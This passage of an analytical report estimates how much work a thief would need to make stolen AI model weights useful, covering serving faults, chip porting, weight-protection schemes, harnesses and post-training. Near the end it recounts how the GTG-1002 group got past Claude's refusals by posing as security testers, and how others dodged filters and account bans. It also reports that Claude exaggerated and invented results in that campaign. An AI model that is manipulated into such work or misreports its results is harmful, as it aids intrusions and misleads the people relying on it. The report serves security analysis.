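One such developer is Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models. The company's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) reported that its Kimi K2 model performed inconsistently across hosts, and that customers could not easily check this. Moonshot therefore published a test. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* explains that the test sends a host the same prompts that Moonshot used on its own service and compares the results. It concentrates on *tool calls*, the structured requests a model generates to have other software run a program or search the web.

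An engineer tried this test with vLLM, a widely used free serving program, and described the results in vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*. Moonshot's own service had produced 1,286 valid tool calls from about 4,000 requests, with no errors in their form. The same model on vLLM produced 218, or 17% as many. The engineer found three causes:

- vLLM left out a short marker that shows the model where its own turn begins, because a security check in vLLM discarded the setting that adds it. The model then continued the user's text instead of answering.
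- When an earlier message was empty, vLLM converted it into a different data format, and Kimi's template for prompts then inserted a stray piece of code into the text.
- The model sometimes labelled a tool call in a slightly wrong format, and vLLM threw the whole call away. Moonshot's service avoids this by correcting the labels in earlier messages before the model reads them.

After Moonshot's engineers corrected the template, valid calls rose to 1,007 in the engineer's results table, or 971 in the accompanying text. But 318 of the 1,325 attempted calls still failed, and some of these were for tools that the user hadn't made available. Moonshot's service uses a component called the Enforcer to prevent the model from naming such tools, and vLLM had no equivalent at the time. The post doesn't give the number of days the repairs took.

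All of these faults were in the software that prepares the model's input and reads its output, not in the weights or the architecture. The Enforcer and the correction of labels existed only in Moonshot's own service, so someone with just the weights might not know that anything was missing. Someone who had also copied Moonshot's serving code would have both components from the start. A thief would also lack the help of Moonshot's engineers, who explained one of the faults and fixed the other two.

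Faults like these matter most in long tasks. If 76% of tool calls are valid and failures are independent, the chance that ten calls in a row are all valid is only 6%. A good harness can catch a failed call and let the model try again, so the real loss would be smaller.

Moonshot later extended its test. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, released with Kimi K2.6, traces many early complaints to hosts that had used the wrong settings for choosing each token. Even with the correct settings, Moonshot still found widespread differences between its service and others. The new test has six parts, including long mathematical answers, which expose faults in working memory that do not show up in short answers. The full test took about 15 hours on two servers with eight Nvidia chips each, which would cost $480 at $2 per chip per hour.

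So a thief could afford to check whether a stolen model works properly. The thief would need a score to compare against, but developers often publish their models' benchmark scores. Kimi K2.6, for example, scores 98.4% on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils. A thief whose copy scored 80% would know that something was wrong but would not know the cause.

The best-known comparison of hosts involves gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis gave each host's version the same AIME questions 32 times. Six hosts had a median score of 93.3%, while Amazon scored 83.3% and Microsoft's Azure 80%. The AIME has 30 questions, so Azure's version typically got four more wrong than the best ones. (Another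 host, CompactifAI, scored 36.7%, but it sells heavily compressed models, so its score mostly shows what compression can cost.)

Azure's fault was simply that it used an old version of vLLM that ignored the setting for how long the model should reason, so the model reasoned for a medium time even when the customer asked for more. Microsoft fixed this by mid-August, within about ten days of the model's release. On 20 August Azure scored 93.3%, as did Groq, up from an initial 86.7%. Amazon's score had fallen to 80%, and Google's cloud service, which was new to the comparison, scored 83.3%.

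Amazon and Google have plenty of chips and engineers, so their scores suggest that resources alone don't prevent these faults. But the hosts may have had little reason to hurry, since customers may never notice slightly worse answers. A government that had stolen one important model would probably work on it until it performed properly.

Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes similar tests on several open-weight models and calls the choice of host the biggest source of variation in scores. Hosts were noticeably worse at serving GLM-4.6, which was new at the time, than the more established Qwen3. Some cut answers short or set lower length limits than they advertised. Amazon's version of gpt-oss performed the same at all three reasoning levels because the setting was lost between Amazon and the intermediary Epoch AI used to send its requests. Some failures occurred because overloaded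 hosts refused requests, which would not affect a thief with a private server.

These differences have lasted. *Token Arena* (2026), a benchmark of AI services, compared 19 services running gpt-oss-120b and found that their scores still differed by up to 9.5 percentage points on the AIME questions and 4.8 points on a broader set of tests. The services differed much more in efficiency, as the energy needed per correct answer, which the benchmark estimates with a model, varied by a factor of 6.2.

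A copy of a model can give different output from the original without giving worse output. *DiFR* (2025) checked five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, by giving each the same 2,000 prompts and comparing about 500,000 tokens of output per host with those of a reference copy. Some hosts matched the reference much more closely than others. These differences show that some hosts used a different set-up, such as coarser rounding of the weights, but they don't show that those hosts' answers were less useful.

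Excluding the heavily compressed version, faulty serving lowered these hosts' scores by roughly 5 to 15 percentage points on tests where the model answers questions. Kimi K2 lost most of its ability to use tools until engineers repaired the faults. A bad serving stack could therefore leave agents built on a stolen model barely working, even though someone who stole the model for advice might hardly notice the faults.

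### Three faults at Anthropic

A developer can also run its own model badly. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. Anthropic had the weights, the code and the people who wrote it, but still needed between eight days and a month to fix each fault.

| Fault | Effect | Known extent | Time from start to fix |
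|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | Worse answers | 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, 16% in the worst hour | 30 days, and up to two more weeks to reach every platform |
| A wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code | Some requests to three models | 8 days |
| A bug in the compiler, which translates programs into instructions for TPUs | The most probable next token sometimes disappeared | Claude Haiku 3.5, and possibly some requests to two other models | 10 days for Haiku 3.5, 18 days for Opus 3 |

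The compiler bug shows why such faults can be hard to find. In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes vanished because two parts of the calculation rounded numbers differently, and they added a temporary workaround. In August 2025 they corrected the rounding and removed the workaround, which had been hiding another bug in a fast but approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. That method sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only for certain numbers of simultaneous requests and certain models. The bug could also appear or disappear when engineers switched on their debugging tools.

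Anthropic's usual tests had not detected the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Users began to complain in early August, and the company opened its investigation late that month. Its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that it had identified the causes and put fixes in place by 12 September. A thief with few users would receive fewer complaints that could reveal such problems.

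All three faults arose because Anthropic was changing a service for millions of people. It was directing requests to different kinds of server, distributing the load between them and speeding up token selection. A thief who runs one copy for a few users doesn't need any of this, so the faults don't show that a thief would need a month to reach the same quality. Anthropic solved the compiler problem by switching to an exact method, which was only slightly slower. A thief could use simple, exact methods from the beginning and accept the lower speed.

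The engineering needed therefore grows with the number of users, as the cost of chips does. Someone who only needs a first useful output can avoid most of these faults. A group that runs 30,000 agents has to make the software fast, which introduces the kind of shortcuts that caused two of Anthropic's three faults.

### Moving a model to different chips

A thief may use a different type of chip from the developer. Anthropic runs Claude on Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and says each needs its own optimizations. Two of the faults in the table affected only TPUs, which shows that a model can work on one type of chip and fail on another.

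In *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies*, Durner compared the smaller gpt-oss-20b on two combinations of chip and serving software. His security test results sometimes differed between the two by 10 percentage points or more. Both chips, a consumer graphics card and a data-centre chip, came from Nvidia, so the serving software may explain more of the gap than the chips do.

Speed usually suffers more than correctness. In the AMD case that SemiAnalysis documented, DeepSeek's V4 ran at launch, but very slowly. A thief who needed only a few answers could have used it then. In a more extreme example, llama.cpp, Gerganov moved LLaMA from graphics cards to ordinary laptop processors within days.

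These cases are only a rough guide to what a Chinese organisation would face if it moved a stolen American model to Huawei's chips. Huawei has its own programming tools, so much of the code written for Nvidia chips or TPUs would need replacing. AMD's rapid progress also depended on its own engineers, and on a model they could study openly. A government could order a domestic chip maker to help, but a criminal group could not. Most of the examples date from 2023 to 2025, and AI has become much better at programming since then, so similar work should now take less time.

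### Can developers make copied weights harder to use?

The difficulties described so far are accidental, but developers could also deliberately make whatever a thief copies hard to use. The main methods researchers have proposed protect against different kinds of theft.

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) considers strangers who pool their computers to train and run a large model. Each participant holds only some consecutive layers, called a stage. The group wants to sell access to the model, which won't work if one member can assemble a complete copy. An attacker could try to do this by repeatedly leaving and rejoining under new names until they had held every stage.

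The defence is to keep changing the stages so that copies taken at different times don't fit together. Suppose one stage ends with a grid of numbers *V* and the next begins with a grid *U*. The two participants choose a random grid *T* that can be reversed. One multiplies *V* by *T*, and the other multiplies *U* by the reverse of *T*. The changes cancel out:

*(V × T) × (T<sup>−1</sup> × U) = V × U*

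If *V* and *U* were single numbers, say 6 and 10, the correct result would be 60. A change with a *T* of 2 leaves the stages holding 12 and 5, which still multiply to 60. A second change with a *T* of 5 leaves them holding 60 and 1, which also multiply to 60. But an attacker who copied the first stage after the first change and the second stage after the second change has 12 and 1, which multiply to 12. The real grids contain far too many numbers for the attacker to guess the missing change, and the participants delete each *T* after using it. Newcomers also have to wait for two changes before joining, because an attacker could undo a single missing change.

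Suppose an attacker controls one computer in a thousand, and the group keeps ten copies of each of eight stages. After 500 changes, the attacker would have about a 95% chance of having held every stage at some point, but with the defence they need a set of stages that match. The chance of getting one is about one in 3 billion, according to Long and colleagues' formula for models whose stages depend on the changes at both ends, which include ordinary language models.

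An attacker can still put mismatched stages together and repair the result by further training. Long and colleagues found that this repair took at least 60% of the tokens needed to train the model from scratch. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so repairing a model that cost $78 million to train would cost at least about $47 million. The attacker would also need suitable training data.

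The tests used two small models, with 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters. After 10,000 changes, their outputs were practically unchanged, as long as the calculations used four bytes per number. With fewer bytes per number, rounding errors build up, and the group has to choose its changes carefully to control them. Making one change every 30 seconds slowed inference by 3% and used 10% more memory on the chips. These overheads are modest, but the results may not hold for a model a thousand times larger.

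A more serious limit is that the leading AI companies keep complete copies of their weights, and someone who takes all the stages at the same moment has a working model. The method might still help against a slow theft. If a limit on outgoing data forced a thief to copy a multi-terabyte model over several weeks, and the weights kept changing during that time, the pieces wouldn't match. This would work only if the thief couldn't reach an unchanging copy. Long and colleagues did not test this use.

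Jain and colleagues propose CloakLM, a system meant to protect weights from a thief who reads them from a running chip. Companies often run their models in data centres that belong to someone else, where another customer, or a person with physical access to the machines, might be able to read a chip's memory or record its traffic. The weights are normally stored in order. CloakLM shuffles the layers, scatters their contents across the chip's memory and limits how much data an outsider can capture. The serving software has a list of where everything is, so the model runs normally, but the thief gets fragments without the list.

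Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM on LLaMA and Qwen models with vLLM, and report speeds close to normal and strong resistance to both kinds of reading. They describe their aim as "cost imposition, not secrecy". CloakLM doesn't stop an attacker who takes over the server's operating system or finds the list. It also doesn't protect stored files, so an employee who copied the original weights would have them in the usual order. CloakLM therefore makes only one route to the weights harder, and a thief would likely try another.

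*Confidential computing* is the most widely available of the three measures, and can make a copied file useless instead of only harder to use. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains how it works for AI models. The developer encrypts the weights, and a server gets the key only after its hardware proves that it is running exactly the software the developer approved. The server then decrypts the weights inside a protected area of the hardware that even its own operating system can't read. Someone who copies the encrypted file can't run the model without the key, no matter how much engineering they do.

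The large cloud companies already offer basic confidential computing, and Nvidia's H100 supports it. RAND strongly recommended it for models that need protection at security levels 4 and 5, with keys that never leave the protected area and safeguards against physical attack. But Jain and colleagues estimate that it increases delay by about 10% to 20%, and say that most inference runs without it.

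This protection also has gaps. Running a model on encrypted weights is too slow to be useful, so the weights have to be decrypted at some point. According to Jain and colleagues, the decrypted weights then sit in the chip's main memory, where someone with the right equipment and physical access might read them. CloakLM's scrambling could help here. Every machine that handles the weights also has to support the protection, and a large model runs on many machines. Pattern Labs and Anthropic did not analyze the connections between AI chips, and they warn that an insecure backup could defeat the protection entirely.

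They also leave out training and research, when staff change the weights and study how the model works. For the most dangerous models, they suggest that a developer might keep the weights inside protected hardware from the start of training, so that not even the developer could read them directly. That would protect against dishonest employees as well as outside thieves, but would probably slow ordinary research on the model.

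## How much of a model's usefulness depends on the tools and training around it?

A stolen model that runs correctly can still only write text. It needs a harness, sometimes called a scaffold, to turn that text into actions. The harness is usually separate from the weights, so a thief also has to steal, find or write one. How well the model uses the harness also depends on post-training.

### How a harness works

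The core of a harness is a loop. METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, describes a very simple harness called ReAct in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). In ReAct, the model takes an action, receives the result and repeats.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* contains a good example. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules. In one test, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, could write and run its own programs while it played. One of the games is a maze with guards and moving patrols. A round of such a game goes roughly like this:

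1. The harness sends the model its instructions, a list of the tools it may use and the current state of the maze, all as text.
2. The model reasons about the maze and replies with an action, such as a request to run a short program that looks for a path.
3. The harness runs the program in a sealed-off part of the computer and adds the output to the conversation.
4. The model reads the output and chooses a move. The harness passes the move to the game, gets back the new state of the maze and starts the next round.

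Astra first wrote a program to find its way through the maze. It then wrote programs to fight the guards, predict the patrols, and compare its predictions with what happened.

A model retains nothing between requests, so the harness has to send the conversation again at every step. The conversation gets longer with each action. When it reaches the limit of what the model can read at once, the harness has to shorten it by deleting the oldest messages (*truncation*) or replacing them with a summary (*compaction*). The harness also determines whether the model receives its own earlier reasoning or only the resulting actions.

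Some harnesses add a great deal to this loop. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compared three that programmers use. The free mini-SWE-agent gives the model one tool, for running commands, and cannot shorten the conversation. Its instructions take up about 800 tokens. Anthropic's Claude Code has separate tools for reading, searching and editing files, shortens long conversations, and sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step. OpenCode, which is also free, is closer to Claude Code in design but sends 7,000. Another harness, METR's Triframe, uses many copies of the model. Before each action, one copy gives advice, several others propose actions, and others rate the proposals. Triframe then carries out only the highest-rated one.

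### What a poor memory costs

In July 2026, OpenAI's staff were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the official harness. The harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also truncated the conversation at 175,000 characters. If each picture of the board took up 4,000 characters, the model would lose access to its first moves after about 43 turns. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of truncation, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much.

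OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's reply that the official harness omits developer-specific settings to keep the comparison fair. But ARC Prize later measured the effect of such settings itself, testing Astra in two harnesses in September. In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it selects to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own retained reasoning and compaction.

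| How much Astra reasoned | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

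Astra's best score rose from 62.7% with the Standard harness to 99.9% with OpenAI's memory features. The score depended heavily on how much Astra reasoned in the Standard harness, but hardly at all with the memory features. Astra also used 49% fewer tokens with the memory features on the games it solved in both harnesses.

A thief without OpenAI's software might still get the model to score above 62.7%. ARC Prize needed OpenAI's service to preserve the reasoning because OpenAI hides it from customers. Someone who runs the weights can see everything the model writes, so they could keep the reasoning with fairly simple software. Compaction may be harder to copy well, because OpenAI trains its models on long conversations that it has summarized, and a thief's summaries might suit the model less. ARC Prize changed both features together, so its results don't show how much each contributed.

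The gap is better evidence of how much worse a model performs when it is run in a way its training did not prepare it for. OpenAI says it had already been surprised by a low score on another public benchmark and found that the tester's harness was dropping the reasoning. Competent outsiders can evidently make this mistake without noticing, as they did with the serving faults in open-weight models. The mistake is easy to correct once someone has explained it, and OpenAI has now published the explanation. ARC Prize also makes its testing software for ARC-AGI-3 freely available.

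Astra was still of some use with the wrong memory, and ARC Prize described both of its best scores as records. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, so the gap between the same two harnesses might be much smaller, or larger, on a task such as finding flaws in a large program.

### Smaller differences in programming

Researchers have compared harnesses most often on programming, and most recent comparisons find small differences. Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real faults in public software projects. A model's score varies somewhat between identical runs, and earlier comparisons had mostly run each combination once, so Liu and Han repeated many runs to see whether switching harnesses changed scores more than rerunning the same combination did.

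Changing the harness usually made little difference to the results. On the 45 hardest tasks, it reversed the outcome of 13% of tasks in the median comparison, the same share as rerunning the same harness. Changing the model reversed 26%. On 445 easier tasks, the average difference in success rate between the Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent harnesses was 0.2 percentage points across four models.

The result for Claude Opus 5.5 is the closest to a thief's situation, because Anthropic makes both the model and Claude Code. Opus 5.5 solved 36, 37 and 36 of the 45 hard tasks in three runs with Claude Code, 37 with mini-SWE-agent and 38 with OpenCode. Claude Code was about 2 points ahead on the easier tasks, but this could be chance. Someone who stole Opus 5.5 and got it running properly could apparently download a harness and lose very little performance on work of this kind. However, Opus 5.5 solved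 at least 93% of the easier tasks in every harness, which leaves little room for a better harness to raise the score.

There were exceptions. With Qwen3.8-27B, a small open-weight model, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two harnesses, probably because it didn't prompt the model to continue when a reply exceeded the maximum length, while Claude Code did. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks. A thief could therefore get better results by trying several harnesses with the stolen model.

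The choice of harness had a larger effect on cost. With GLM-5.3-Flash, each solved task cost about three times as much in Claude Code as in OpenCode, although Claude Code did not solve detectably more tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found a similar pattern with three other open-weight models. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent and 1.3 million in Pi, another harness. The choice of harness explained only 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. Using two or three times as many tokens makes little difference to one user, but someone running 30,000 agents could need hundreds of additional chips.

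METR had reached a similar conclusion in February 2026. It measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code did better than the very simple ReAct in 50.7% of METR's statistical resamples, about what chance would give. With GPT-5, Codex, OpenAI's harness for programmers, did better than Triframe in only 14.5%. METR notes that Claude Code and Codex are mainly for people who check the work as it proceeds, whereas its tests ran unsupervised. The pattern extends to office work. *BankerToolBench* (2026) tried three free harnesses on investment-banking tasks and found that the choice of harness had a modest effect on quality and a substantial one on running time.

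### Why other studies find large effects

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects examples of much bigger gaps between harnesses. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with SWE-Agent, which is built for programming, and 34% with HAL Generalist, a general-purpose harness. GPT-5 scored 46% with SWE-Agent and 12% with HAL Generalist. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who studied results from the same leaderboard, argue that in some cases asking which harness someone is using makes nearly as much sense as asking which model.

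These findings are compatible with Liu and Han's if the main danger is a harness that doesn't fit the task. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. A poor fit can waste more than half of a model's capability, while competent harnesses perform similarly.

Newer models may also depend less on the harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, gathers published scores on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the harness, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 33.6% to 53.6%. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the range was only 73.2% to 77.6%. The scores come from different teams and the last range combines two models, so the trend is rough. According to the survey, developers' private harnesses have an advantage of 2% to 4% over the best public ones.

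Programming work also stays in files on the computer, which a model can reread if it has lost its earlier reasoning. This advantage probably explains some of the contrast with the ARC-AGI-3 games. A model working for days on a task that leaves less of a record would need better memory than these tests require, and public comparisons provide little evidence about tasks of that length.

### Can a stolen model build its own harness?

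Astra's programs for the maze game are a small example of a model making the tools it lacks. Researchers have gone further and automated the improvement of harnesses. Their software has a model attempt a set of tasks, examines its failures, changes the harness and keeps the changes that seem to help.

*MemoHarness* (2026) did this with GPT-5.3-Codex and then tested the finished harness with six other models. All six scored higher on a test of command-line tasks, by 4 to 23 percentage points. *HarnessCompass* (2026) started with a harness that could only run commands and improved it with GPT-5.4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 73.8% with the improved harness and 70.0% with the original. If harnesses carry over from one model to another, a thief could prepare one with a legally available model before stealing anything.

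But the gains don't always carry over to new tasks. *TransHarness* (2026) tested two earlier methods of automatic improvement on a programming benchmark that neither had used. One reduced DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score from 73.2% to 69.0%, and the other raised it by only 0.3 points. Automatic improvement also needs a quick and reliable score for each attempt, which software testing provides but many other uses of a stolen model lack.

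A model can only build tools if it already has some way to run programs, so the thief has to supply a first harness. This harness can be basic, since Opus 4.5 did about as well in METR's simple loop as in Anthropic's own product.

### The Claude Code leak

In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally exposed a harness without a model, the reverse of a weight theft. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) reports that a security researcher, Chaofan Shou, found the complete source code of Claude Code on npm, a public site for sharing software. Anthropic had left a file in the published package that exposed the code. Within hours people had copied it to several public repositories.

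*Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the leak contained about 500,000 lines of code in roughly 1,900 files. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release and said that no sensitive customer data or credentials were exposed. The package did not include the model's weights. An early version of Claude Code had leaked in a similar way in February 2025.

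Nolan points out that competitors could study the code to improve their own products. Roy Paz, a researcher at the security firm LayerX, thought the code might also help sophisticated attackers understand how Anthropic's models work and how the company runs them. Neither gives evidence that this has happened.

The leak probably gave outsiders less new capability than its size suggests. Anyone could already install Claude Code, and Liu and Han ran six models from other companies in it, using software that translates between Claude Code and those models. The source code also lets outsiders see how Claude Code works and change it. But Claude Code did no better than free harnesses in most of the tests above, so having the source wouldn't make a weaker model perform as well as Claude.

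A person who also had Claude's weights would gain more, because the code shows which instructions and tools Anthropic uses with its models. The leaked version might stay useful for some time. Liu and Han found that the number of hard tasks Claude Opus 5 solved differed by at most one between a year-old release of Claude Code and a current one. But they used only 45 tasks, so they could easily have missed a difference of several points.

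### How much is post-training worth?

The other contribution to a model's usefulness is training after the main run. In 2023 Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common measure for improvements of this kind, including tools, harnesses and better ways of wording a request. They asked how much more compute the developer would have had to spend on the main training run to get the same improvement:

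*compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C*

Here *C* is the compute used to train the model, and *C′* is the compute that a model without the improvement would need to perform equally well. For example, researchers trained Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It outperformed GPT-3 on some tests of facts and mathematics, although GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train. The gain on those tests was therefore more than 20. Teaching the model to use the tools took about 0.1% of its original training compute.

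Most of the improvements that Davidson and colleagues examined had a gain above 5, and many had a gain above 20. The one-time training typically cost less than 1% of the original training run, and sometimes less than 0.01%. For a model that cost $78 million to train, the reported figure for GPT-4, those limits are $780,000 and $7,800. Some improvements didn't change the cost of each answer, but one agent harness raised it about 80-fold, and a method that generated 100 solutions and picked the best raised it 200-fold.

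A gain of 20 on arithmetic makes a model as good at arithmetic as one with 20 times the training, but not necessarily as good at other tasks. Davidson and colleagues took their data from other people's papers, could often calculate only a minimum gain, and left out the cost of labour. Their examples also predate reasoning models such as o1, whose developers put far more effort into later training, so the low percentages may no longer hold. Their method still shows that whoever holds a stolen model can keep improving it with techniques that other people invent after the theft.

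### Finished models and unfinished checkpoints

Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training. A thief who steals one of these *checkpoints* may get a much less useful model than the one the developer sells, even if the file is the same size.

A model stolen before it has been trained to follow instructions can be much less useful than the finished version. OpenAI gave its 2022 model InstructGPT this further training. Davidson and colleagues estimated that it used about 0.31% of the training compute and produced a compute-equivalent gain of more than 3,900 for following instructions, but they found no gain on many other language tests. The training had mostly made existing knowledge easier to use. A thief with an earlier checkpoint would have to do this training, which requires suitable examples and people who know how. For today's models, this stage also includes long practice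 at reasoning and using tools, which is harder to replace.

Training may fit a model too closely to one harness. Liu and Han cite research in which models trained on examples from one harness lost up to 29 points in another. In *CoTrace* (2026), two methods of further training enabled a model to solve 10 and 12 more tasks in the original setting. With a different harness and different tasks, the model without further training solved an average of 18.7 of 89 tasks, the version trained with the first method solved 18.3, and the version trained with the second solved about one more than the model without further training. Because both the harness and the tasks changed, the weaker results can't be attributed to the harness alone.

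*Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) suggests that a little more training can fix such a mismatch. In its test on simple web pages, a model at first did worse with a new harness that let it make several clicks at once. After training with the new harness, it did better than a model that had kept training with the old one. Claude Opus 5.5 did well in other companies' harnesses, so the strongest models may not need this extra training for ordinary programming.

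### What a well-funded adversary could add

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested what further training could add to the model's capabilities. People with a model's weights can remove the safeguards its developer trained into it, so testing only the released version would have underestimated the risk. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to make the model as capable as they could in biology and hacking.

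OpenAI's team imagined an adversary who had technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data, and at least a million dollars for chips, but who could not have made a model like gpt-oss from scratch. The team used the company's own training methods on a nearly finished checkpoint. For biology, they trained the model to use a web browser and gave it specialist questions. For hacking, they used 264 practice challenges from security competitions.

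The biology scores rose substantially, mainly because the model stopped refusing and made better use of the browser. On OpenAI's tests, it beat o3, a closed OpenAI model, by one point in one case and did worse in the others. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than an open-weight DeepSeek model.

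Training gpt-oss for hacking raised its score on professional-level challenges only slightly, by an amount that could be chance, and the score stayed below o3's. Neither model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures happened because the model managed its time badly, misused tools or gave up on promising ideas, rather than because it lacked security knowledge. Other methods, including a harness that proposed several actions and chose among them, added no more than four points.

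OpenAI concluded in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that the further-trained model did not reach its "High" risk level in either field. In biology, that level means giving beginners meaningful help with creating known threats. The conclusion should be treated with caution because OpenAI was deciding whether to release its own product, although it also had better training methods than most adversaries would. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their harness basic, so someone else might make the model more capable.

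The hacking result suggests that a million dollars of specialist training adds little to a model that has already had extensive general training. A thief who takes a finished frontier model may therefore gain little from training it further, and has less need to, because the model is already far stronger than gpt-oss. Further training could affect an unfinished checkpoint quite differently, but Wallace and colleagues did not test one from an early stage.

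## What must someone with only access or outputs still build?

Someone who uses a frontier model through an account immediately benefits from the developer's chips, serving stack and post-training, and gets new versions as they come out. But the developer keeps control of the system and can cut off the user's access.

### Renting a finished model

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a studio in China that ran more than 20 dating apps on rented models. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude played more than 4,700 invented people and handled about 2.36 million messages in conversations with at least 25,000 users. The studio needed no AI chips of its own, but it had to write the apps, collect payments and use other companies' models for pictures and suggested replies. It also recruited real people for live video calls, which Claude could not do.

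The studio got its access through resellers. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) mentions one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic closed. Other users steal their access. According to Anthropic, suspected members of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and threatens to publish it unless paid, used a victim's key to an AI service for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

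A well-organised user can therefore replace a lost account fairly easily, but filters are harder to get around. Anthropic describes researchers whose work could have made dangerous pathogens even more dangerous. Its filters blocked such requests on the stronger models, so the researchers used two of its weakest models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic thinks they got mostly clerical help. A thief with the weights of the strongest model would not have faced those filters.

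### What the GTG-1002 hackers built

State hackers need more from a model than a dating app does. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group broke into a handful of them.

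The group used Claude Code, so it started with a good model and a working harness. It built a framework around them that divided each operation into small tasks, gave them to separate copies of Claude and combined the results. The framework also recorded progress so that Claude could resume an operation days later. Most of the tools the group connected to Claude were free programs that legitimate security testers use. The group wrote little new attack software and mainly wrote code to make existing programs work together.

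The operators also had to deceive Claude, which Anthropic trains to refuse such work, by pretending to be security testers.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and testing a weakness, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. In another, Claude worked through a stolen database for 2 to 6 hours, and a person needed 5 to 20 minutes. If the shortest reviews went with the shortest tasks, people contributed about 3% to 5% of the time in these examples. Their share of the whole campaign was higher, probably because they also chose the targets and started each operation.

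Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check all its results. The group got into "a handful" of its 30 targets. If that means five, it failed with the other 25. Anthropic detected the group because the attack was so sustained, and closed its accounts over the following ten days.

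This is Anthropic's own account, and the company could see only what the group did with Claude. The account doesn't include how long the framework took to build, the most useful number for estimating the integration barrier. The group was also well funded and professional before it used Claude. Its success shows that a model can save skilled hackers a lot of labour, but not that a beginner could have run the same campaign.

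Anthropic predicted in 2025 that less experienced groups would follow GTG-1002, and its September 2026 report gives examples. Anyone can now download attack frameworks that do much of what GTG-1002's did. In one case, suspected ShinyHunters members took data belonging to about 200 customers of a software company, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic selected these cases because they were notable, so they are weak evidence of how often such attempts fail. But they suggest that getting the kind of software GTG-1002 had to write for itself was no longer much of an obstacle a year later.

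Attackers who lose an account also keep their framework. GTG-1002 could presumably have connected its framework to another company's model, or to an open-weight model on its own machines, and continued with somewhat worse results.

### Copying a model from its answers

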